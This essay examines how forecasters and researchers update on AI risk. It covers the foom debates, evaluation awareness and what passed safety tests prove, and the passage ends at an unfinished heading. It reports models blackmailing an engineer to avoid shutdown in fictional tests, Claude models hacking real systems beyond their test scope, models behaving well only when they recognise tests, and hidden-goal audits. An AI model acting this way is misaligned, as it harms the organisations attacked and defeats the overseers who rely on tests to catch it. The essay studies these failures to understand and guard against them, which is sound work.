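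Experts and superforecasters have converged most clearly on how important AI will be and when it will reach human-level ability. They also largely agree about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, slightly more than the experts' 62%. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, while others doubted the rules would come in time.

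## How the two camps read progress in language models

Surveys measure how far forecasts moved but rarely record why. To learn why, we need people who wrote down their expectations before language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) became capable, and who wrote about the models again afterwards. A few people in each camp did both, and most of them concluded that events had supported their original view. Several had a fair case, because the evidence from language models had not yet tested what they had argued.

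### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Yudkowsky's argument rested on feedback. If a researcher of fixed ability improves a machine by the same amount each year, the machine's ability *y* rises in a straight line. If the machine does the research, the rate of improvement depends on the ability it already has. In the simplest case this gives

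d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*

which is the equation for compound interest, and its solution is exponential growth. Yudkowsky thought that an AI rewriting its own code would have much stronger feedback than this. It would either stall quickly or take off, since steady growth in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

Hanson replied that dozens of factors usually speed each other up and that the total still tends to grow at an ordinary exponential rate. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s, partly to build better tools faster. The team did not take over, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he expected gradual change, like the Agricultural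 or Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected a small team with a few deep insights, though he added that his argument would work as well for a two-year takeoff as for a one-week one. When they debated again in person in 2011, he remarked that they both knew Aumann's theorem and should have agreed by now, and called their failure to do so "really quite embarrassing".

The development of language models seems closer to what Hanson expected. Large companies built them with widely shared methods, enormous amounts of data and growing computing power, and no small team pulled far ahead. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson wrote that the new systems had simple values separate from the rest of the system, that they did almost nothing to improve themselves, and that the best were only slightly ahead of the second and third best. He concluded that they offered little support for foom, but called this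 weak evidence because he thought advanced AI was still a long way off.

Hanson's point about self-improvement has held up poorly, since AI systems now help write their successors' software, but his point about close competition has held up better. In 2023 he argued again that foom requires several rare things at once, including a very uneven advance and a technology that improves abilities broadly (*What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson, 2023). A reader objected that these two are linked, because a system able to improve itself would produce that kind of uneven advance. If so, multiplying their separate probabilities makes foom look less likely than it is.

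None of this was direct evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. One of the positions Yudkowsky listed in 2008 was that "testing is not sufficient to guarantee that values have been successfully transmitted," so a well-behaved model would not have reassured him much.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano shared Yudkowsky's concern but expected a more gradual path. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, so people would live through very strange times before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected output to grow about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over this in a long written exchange.

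Yudkowsky denied that a system with 95% of the necessary technology must have at least 10% of the impact. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of a human brain but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select AI for it, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it showed only that AI might differ from evolution, not that it would.

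Yudkowsky also gave a reason why an AI's behavior might change suddenly. A system that could hide 95% of what its actions meant would wait, because it would expect to be caught, while one that could hide everything would act. Before either existed, he wrote, some weaker system would learn to avoid whatever its operators disliked, and they would praise it for being good. He offered this explanation before well-behaved models appeared. But good behavior can't give much support to a view on which dangerous systems would behave well too.

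The two men informally kept track of whose view new results supported. In a later conversation that autumn, Yudkowsky called one result "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Soon afterwards he said that another, a program reported to learn Atari games very efficiently, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if the report was true. They also disagreed about results they both already knew. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had caught people with Hanson's outlook unprepared. Christiano thought it was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

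#### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction that would help settle their disagreement, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano had first said 4%, but raised his estimate after looking through past papers and finding that in some years four correct answers out of six were enough for gold. He kept 4% for a harder target, solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests through 2025.

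He also wrote down how a gold would change his mind.

| Christiano's estimate | Before | After a gold | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | × 2.0 |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | × 2.3 |

Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and a hard takeoff is a sudden one. Christiano suggested that an observer who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally might trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much without one. Readers thought the factor of two was too large for a question neither man had studied for long, and Christiano agreed that a smaller update would be reasonable.

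The gold came in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company's model had worked under the same rules as human contestants, with no tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. The model solved five of the six problems and missed the hardest, so his other prediction held. He had said in advance that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction, but less.

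Christiano and Yudkowsky were both already concerned about catastrophe, and an AI winning gold at the olympiad was not direct evidence about whether AI would be safe. Christiano called the bet "mostly just a brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Much of the 2022 discussion was also about specialized theorem provers and programs for solving geometry problems, whereas OpenAI's gold came from a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language. One reader said in 2025 that they had lost track of "what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result did little to explain why he and Christiano had disagreed. By November 2026 Christiano thought the risk of an AI takeover was severe and close, for reasons that went well beyond the olympiad.

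### LeCun, Belrose and Pope, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Among the skeptics, Yann LeCun made the clearest predictions about language models, and several were wrong. In early 2022 he argued on the Lex Fridman podcast that text alone would not teach a model basic facts about the physical world, such as that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later models answered such questions easily. In 2023 he argued that errors would build up. If each new word has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays correct is

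(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a 1% chance of error per word, a 1,000-word answer would be right about 0.004% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Newer models check and correct their work, and now finish software tasks that take skilled people many hours.

LeCun's low estimate of the danger did not depend on these predictions. He thought language models would not lead to human-level AI, and he expected engineers to build human-level systems around explicit objectives and guardrails. Progress in language models was therefore strong evidence against his view of that technology, but much weaker evidence against his reasons for expecting people to stay in control of the systems that replaced it.

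Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope took language models more seriously and reached a similar conclusion about the danger. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers can read and adjust every number inside a neural network, while parents and the brain's own reward circuits shape children successfully with far less access. They also expected models to absorb human values early in training, because the text they learn from is full of those values. A reader of the value dispute described below objected to the first point, saying that access to a system's internals doesn't mean anyone understands them. That is true, but developers can change a network through training without understanding it. It is harder to know whether a system that behaves well in familiar situations after training will also behave well in unfamiliar ones.

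Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor relied less on how models work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity had, because organizations adopt new tools slowly and ordinary safeguards can limit what a system is allowed to do. They restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They still expect people and organizations to set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks.

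This is a real update about capability, but their main argument still stands because it separated capability from effects from the beginning. The economy's ordinary growth so far fits both their view and Yudkowsky's, since he expected output to stay on trend until the end. Among these forecasts, continued ordinary growth counts mainly against Christiano's four-year doubling, and only if the danger arrives before the doubling.

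### Whether models' grasp of human values should reassure anyone

In 2023, GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argued that this should make MIRI's researchers somewhat less worried. Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger disagreed, and much of the dispute was about what MIRI had said before.

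Barnett's claim concerned what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as a person would. He did not accuse MIRI's researchers of having thought that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Understanding alone doesn't solve the problem, because a system that understands people might lie or stay silent. But anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a usable answer. Barnett did not say that GPT-4 had solved the separate problem of getting a powerful AI to care about that answer.

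Both camps can find support in the older texts. In one of Yudkowsky's early essays, someone wishes to get their mother out of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by moving her farther from its center, with no regard for whether she survives. The wish left out nearly everything the wisher wanted. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he called the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because someone told it to fill a cauldron, a fairly realistic picture of AI. He drew a diagram with two arrows, one for getting the objective right and one for connecting the AI to it, and called both critical.

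MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports the opposite reading just as easily. It says that even if a system is clever enough to work out the intended goals, developers must still build it to pursue them. People, for example, understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. However, the agenda also says that writing out people's full intentions in a form a machine can use is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks.

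Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to model what people approve of. The complexity of human wishes mattered to him instead because it made the target for an AI's preferences small and easy to miss. Another participant answered that everyone agreed about superintelligence, and that the surprise was that weaker systems had come to understand so much. A MIRI researcher granted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language skills so early and said this had updated some of their models, but he denied that it solved a large part of the problem.

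Barnett was largely right about the history. MIRI had described specifying human values as a hard problem in its own right, and it has turned out to be easier than MIRI's texts suggest, at least at the level of ordinary human judgment. MIRI was right that it had long treated motivation as a further problem and that GPT-4's answers did not solve it. The claim that understanding human values was never the hard part holds for superintelligence, but not for the practical task of giving developers something to aim at.

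Suppose a good outcome needs both a usable statement of human values and an AI that cares about it, and that language models raise the chance of getting the first from 50% to 95%. How much this should lower anyone's concern depends on how hard it is to make an AI care about those values.

| Chance that the AI cares, given a usable statement | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
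| 90% | 55% | 14.5% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two people could agree about GPT-4 and be reassured by it to very different degrees. Someone who thinks there is almost no hope of giving an AI the right motivations barely changes their estimate of the risk, and would have said so in advance.

Commenters in the thread also discussed the second problem. One MIRI defender compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers, and argued that such a short instruction solves nothing. Others replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system making the decision. Another critic asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely *predicted* human preferences and did not hold them, and what observation would distinguish the two. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, replied that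 he thought current models did care about our preferences in some sense, but doubted that powerful ones would do so robustly. He wrote that he would change his mind if developers could make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

Yudkowsky did change his estimate of the risk, mostly upward. He called the rise of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because nobody can read what a neural network has learned. He saw language models as a small update in favor of success, since human sentences might play a central part in how an AI thinks. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares built their case on the first point. They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that training for a behavior does not determine what the system will want. Their example is that evolution rewarded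 our ancestors for finding calories, but their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener that has none. In 2008, Yudkowsky had worried about a program that improved its own code haphazardly until its values froze. By 2025 he was worried about a network that nobody had designed in detail, but his conclusion was the same.

### Shorter timelines and easier instruction

Language models thus gave people two pieces of news. Advanced AI would probably arrive sooner than most had thought, and early versions of it were fairly easy to instruct. The first raises concern and the second lowers it, but they act on different parts of an estimate:

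risk by 2100 = chance of powerful AI by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

In the 2023 collaboration, both camps put the chance that powerful AI would be developed at about 90%, so even complete certainty could raise their risk estimates by only about an eighth. That chance matters more for a nearer deadline. If Christiano's chance of transformative AI by 2040 went from 25% to 40%, his estimate of the risk by that date would rise by 60% even if he thought the technology no more dangerous. Otherwise, shorter timelines raise the estimates only by making the technology seem more dangerous, usually because they leave less time for safety research and regulation. People who doubt that such preparation is needed have little reason to change their estimates when timelines shorten.

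Geoffrey Hinton gave most weight to the first piece of news. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had come to suspect that digital systems have a better way of learning than brains do, partly because many copies of one model can share everything each learns. Yoshua Bengio, another neural network pioneer, also shortened his forecast that year. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but after ChatGPT he thought it might take 5 to 20 years. He saw no reliable method for controlling it by then. Neither man said that the chatbots of 2023 were hard to instruct.

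Barnett, Belrose and Pope gave most weight to the second piece of news. They accepted that AI was advancing quickly and thought current models were better evidence about control than arguments written before such models existed. LeCun discounted both pieces of news because he expected a different kind of system to matter.

### Later changes of mind

After 2024 it became less clear that models were getting easier to control, because developers relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Fernando Borretti, a programmer and blogger, explains in *The Education of a Doomer* (2026) how this helped turn his optimism into extreme concern. Like Barnett, he had once been reassured because early language models understood human morality and could discuss it at length, and their failures were small. He now thinks that reinforcement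 learning has made models more capable, harder to understand and increasingly misaligned, and that incidents have become more serious.

His other reasons have little to do with how models behave. He used to assume that people would want to stay in control of AI, but he no longer does after watching them let it write their essays and code and treat it as an oracle. He also fears that a state would have no reason to look after citizens whose work and consent it didn't need. Even a complete solution to the technical problem could leave both worries unresolved.

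A safety researcher looking at much the same period in early 2026 found some grounds for hope. *Have we already lost?* (2026) argues that improvised, experimental alignment methods had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people had expected. Models were still poor at acting covertly, their written reasoning was still useful for monitoring them, and no model had tried to sabotage a laboratory's work. The researcher offered these points as relief from a growing pessimism about the field's overall plan. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents came later, and it makes the points about covert action and sabotage harder to rely on.

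Some people grew less worried in 2025. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum reported lowering their estimate of the risk from about 5% to about 1%, but warned that the post had taken half an hour. The writer's reasons were mostly about society. Many companies were sharing the revenue from AI, so no single one seemed likely to dominate, the public was coming to dislike the technology, and forecasts of human-level AI seemed to be moving later. A reader complained that the list, which included several reasons for more concern, did not explain a fivefold drop. Forecasts have since moved earlier again, which removes only the reason about timing.

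Accounts like these come from people who chose to write them. Someone whose estimate has stayed at 3% for four years has little to report, and a dramatic change attracts more readers than a small one. Most LEAP participants hardly changed their forecasts of AI's importance between 2025 and 2026, and presumably few of them published an essay about it. We therefore can't tell from these accounts how many experts have changed their minds, or in which direction experts in general are shifting.

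A large change in an estimate can also come mostly from rethinking an earlier adjustment, rather than from strong new evidence. Another forum writer, who published the calculation, went from 3.38% in 2025 to 17.42% in 2026. The estimate from the writer's own reasoning about AI had risen only from 37.5% to 42.2%. In 2025 the writer had cut that figure by more than a factor of ten, partly because past predictions of doom had failed and partly because insiders and good forecasters seemed calm. In 2026 the writer decided that most of this discount had been a mistake. With the old discount, a year of new evidence would have raised the final estimate only to about 4%.

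## What tests on today's systems can show about more capable ones

Language models have mostly done what people asked, and developers now test new models for bad behavior before releasing them. The two camps disagree about how much a good result should ease concern about later, stronger systems. Some concerned researchers argue that nobody can collect the decisive evidence in advance.

### The first critical try

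An AI system too weak to take power has little reason to try. It may behave well because it has the motives its developers intended, or only because it would gain nothing by misbehaving, and these can look the same from the outside. The difference would show in a system strong enough to succeed. But if its motives are not the intended ones, people lose the power to correct the mistake, so developers must get the first such system right using what they learned from weaker ones.

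In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI can't yet kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it can. A method developed before the gap has to work after it the first time anyone relies on it. Yudkowsky had called this the "first critical try" in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He did not think the problem was impossible, and wrote that ordinary science might solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

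A later essay, Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness Upon ASI* (2026), compares the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Watching how someone handles ten dollars doesn't help much, the essay argues, because a patient thief would leave the ten dollars alone. Its engineering examples are space probes. NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapors had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity. The engineers knew the physics and could test parts of the craft on Earth, but they could not reproduce eleven months in zero gravity. The Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio until one update overwrote the code that pointed its antenna, which left engineers unable to send a correction.

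These examples show that careful engineers can fail on a first attempt, but not how often they do. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years when NASA lost contact. Readers of the essay also objected that each side in a war gets only one try, yet one side usually wins, and that the first AI to attempt a takeover would also be doing something for the first time. Another reader pointed out that a system could go wrong without seeking power, by cheating on its tasks or misapplying its training. People would survive that kind of failure and could learn from it.

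Joe Carlsmith holds a more moderate version. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), he defines the critical try as the first point at which AIs could disempower humanity if they tried. He accepts that such a point may come, but adds that people can still learn from smaller failures, for example by catching an AI in an attempt. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, which worked because engineers had practiced in less dangerous but similar enough conditions. Carlsmith worries that such practice may not be possible with AI.

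In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the basic problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers would first get an AI to follow instructions in situations where rebellion could not succeed. They would then have to make sure it was not faking good behavior there, and study how its behavior carries over between situations until they could predict what it would do when rebellion *could* succeed. Carlsmith thinks all of this requires significant scientific progress.

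Critics have accused Yudkowsky of shifting from "you must get it right the first time" to "you can't learn anything beforehand". He rejects the second claim in his 2026 essay. The remaining dispute is about how much weak systems reveal about strong ones, which, as one reader noted, can't be determined from historical analogies.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a safe system passes a certain test 99% of the time, and an unsafe system that can recognize tests passes it 95% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, in favor of safety. Fifty independent passes give

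(0.99 / 0.95)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 7.9

Someone who initially put the chance that the system was unsafe at 20% would end at about 3%. A failure is much more informative than a pass. The unsafe system fails 5% of the time and the safe one 1%, so a single failure is five times as likely if the system is unsafe, which is enough to cancel about 39 passes.

Fifty tests are rarely independent, because tests from one team tend to resemble each other. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an unsafe system recognizes all of the tests and passes them as often as a safe one does, and a 10% chance that it recognizes none and passes each test 59% of the time. Its overall chance of passing any single test is still 95%, but a long run of passes is much weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the tests were independent.

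| Result | Ratio if tests are independent | Ratio if the system recognizes all or none |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1.04 for safety | 1.04 for safety |
| Fifty passes out of fifty | 7.9 for safety | 1.11 for safety |
| One failure in one test | 5 for danger | 5 for danger |
| Two failures in two tests | 25 for danger | 169 for danger |

Fifty passes almost rule out an unsafe system that recognizes none of the tests, but an unsafe system that recognizes all of them would pass every time. More tests can't remove that doubt, just as more runs could not remove the doubt about a test of unknown reliability. The ratio can therefore never exceed 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, and the person who started at 20% would stay above 18%.

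Better tests help far more than additional ones. If a safe system nearly always passed a test and an unsafe one passed only half the time, ten independent passes would be more than 900 times as likely from the safe system. But the real pass rate of an unsafe system is unknown, and people who estimate it differently will draw different conclusions from the same clean record.

How much a failure proves also depends on the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that attacks what it takes to be a simulated target might not knowingly attack a real one. If a safe system would fail such a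 test 4% of the time instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio for a failure would be only 1.25.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Its first scan, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million for closer review. Transcripts in which the model could not reach a real system are weak evidence of what it would do if it could, so citing all 481 million makes the result look stronger than it is.

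### Evaluation awareness

It is now realistic to assume that a system might recognize when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behavior on the existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it did.

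Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study the activity inside neural networks, found a pattern associated with this recognition and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction removed only part of the recognition, so the rate without any could be higher. Changing a network's internal activity might also cause some bad behavior directly. Either way, the 0% score did not measure what the testers wanted to know.

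A well-meaning model could notice that a test scenario looks artificial, so recognizing a test doesn't show bad motives. But recognition makes good results harder to interpret, as a dispute over Claude Mythos 5 illustrates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model a hacking challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

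XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. The improvement is good news if it came from training, but we learn almost nothing from it if the models were responding to the test. Running more of the same tests would not settle which explanation is right.

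People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI can accept good test results on today's systems and still worry about more capable ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

### Evidence that might carry over

A common reply to the first-critical-try argument is that capabilities grow gradually, so developers can learn something from each generation of AI about the next. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks, quoted by a reader in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, thinks that AIs may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. This reply works only if systems reveal bad motives while they are still weak, rather than misbehaving only once they can succeed, and if developers have time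 to respond.

The incidents of 2026 partly support the reply, since models misbehaved while people could still catch them. But Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, would not bet on such failures showing researchers how to fix their methods. He sees no conceptual difference between a model that hacks another company to earn a reward in training and one that would try to take over the US government, only a difference in capability. If he is right, evidence from today's systems applies well to more capable ones, and it is alarming.

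Christiano estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He also expects that if the methods fail, they will fail together. If he is right, having many of them adds less protection than it seems to, for the same reason that fifty similar tests add little evidence.

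Researchers can also extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence that a fix can keep working on larger models. Extending the trend further assumes that nothing important changes as models grow. No model in the study had a realistic option of taking power, so the trend can't show how a model with that option would behave.

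Another approach is to build a misaligned model on purpose and see whether the tests catch it. This is the most direct way to estimate how often an unsafe system would pass, which was 95% in the example above. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) summarizes an exercise in which teams searched for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Teams with deeper access to the model found the goal, but the team with only a customer's access did not, which suggests that outside testers need more access than customers get.

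The exercise depends on an artificial flaw resembling a natural one. The researchers had trained the model to conceal its goal, which might make that goal harder to find. But they had also used synthetic documents that made the cause easier to trace than it would be in a real model. Success against such a model is therefore uncertain evidence of how often a naturally misaligned system would pass.

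Interpretability might get around the problem by letting researchers examine a system's internals instead of relying on its behavior. A system that behaves well only during tests should differ internally from one that always behaves well, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 shows that researchers can sometimes find such a difference. This approach depends on their being able to recognize a dangerous pattern and on that pattern meaning the same thing in the next model. Researchers are still far from fully understanding these networks. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to more immediate safety problems. Christiano's group is trying to explain networks well enough to predict when their behavior will change, and he gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

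The need for such methods is growing. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore reveal less about stronger models.

### How well alignment training generalizes

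Developers can't train a model on every situation it will face, so they depend on generalization, where behavior learned in some situations carries over to others. The best evidence that generalization can work comes from research on a failure Anthropic found in 2025. In fictional dilemmas, its models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained an older model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but the model's rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of such examples it fell to about 1%.

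Another training set consisted of examples in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, also helped. In another experiment, these documents and stories about well-behaved AIs together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

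Training on cases like the test also made the test less useful for finding problems, because it improved the score without reducing misbehavior on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

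In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) exposed models to different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models generalized to different values. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means that the final round of training doesn't by itself determine how the model will behave in other situations.

Lindsey is less encouraging overall, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, since only some of their training carried over.

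Skeptics can cite the blackmail research as ordinary engineering, because researchers found a fault, traced its cause and largely removed it within about a year. People worried about catastrophic risk can answer that the first remedy partly hid the fault, and that every dilemma in the study was fictional, so the model never had a real chance to seize power. Kutasov and colleagues say that they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, that their tests can't rule out dangerous behavior elsewhere, and that aligning superintelligent AI is an unsolved problem. Their results are stronger evidence that useful training methods exist than that developers could tell whether those methods had worked on a much more capable system.

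### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that it would very probably have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment. It based the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, and tests of the current models. The limitations it listed included that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

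METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

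Reassurance based on limited capability may not last long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the software tasks AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Longer software tasks don't translate directly into an ability to take power, but METR also found that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Evaluators could therefore be late to notice when limited capability is no longer a good reason for confidence.

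Skeptics can accurately say that METR, an independent evaluator, looked at internal evidence and agreed that the risk was low, while concerned people can accurately say that its main reason would not apply to a stronger model. The finding does little to decide between them, because someone who fears future systems could also have expected the models of mid-2026 to be too weak for a takeover. A finding that a much more capable system posed low risk because of its motives or proven safeguards would be stronger evidence for the skeptics, but only if both camps trusted the methods behind it.

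## Why the same evidence can push people apart

Concerned and skeptical readers could both finish METR's review of Anthropic more confident in their views. One possible cause is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes. But two people can also move apart after seeing the same evidence without either reasoning badly, which philosophers call rational polarization. Reactions to an AI break-in in July 2026 show how hard it is to tell the two apart.

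### The death penalty experiment

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, reports the classic experiment on biased assimilation. They chose 48 Stanford undergraduates with firm views on the death penalty, 24 in favor and 24 against. Each student read two studies that the psychologists had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The psychologists swapped the findings for half of the students, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

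The students first saw only a study's result, and both groups tended to shift slightly toward it. They then read about the study's method, along with criticisms and replies, and much of the shift disappeared if the result was unwelcome. When they rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8, supporters scored the study that found deterrence about three points above the other, and opponents scored it about two points below. By the end, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed.

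Those last answers are the weakest part of the experiment, because the students were estimating how much their own views had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the design in 1993, many students again said they had become more extreme, but attitudes measured before and after showed little sign of it. In 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published larger experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, in which people on both sides moved, on average, in the direction of the evidence.

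People rate evidence more highly when it supports what they want to believe, but evidence against a belief seldom strengthens it. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable backfire.

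Even the lopsided ratings don't prove bias. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and thinks half of all studies are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one 50% of the time. If a study finds no deterrence, Bayes' rule lowers this person's confidence that it is sound from 50% to 26%. If it finds deterrence, that confidence rises to 62%. But a finding of no deterrence still lowers their belief in deterrence from 90% to 79%. They would be wrong to ignore the finding because they now doubt the study, since the 79% already allows for the chance that the study is flawed.

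### Reasonable ways to move apart

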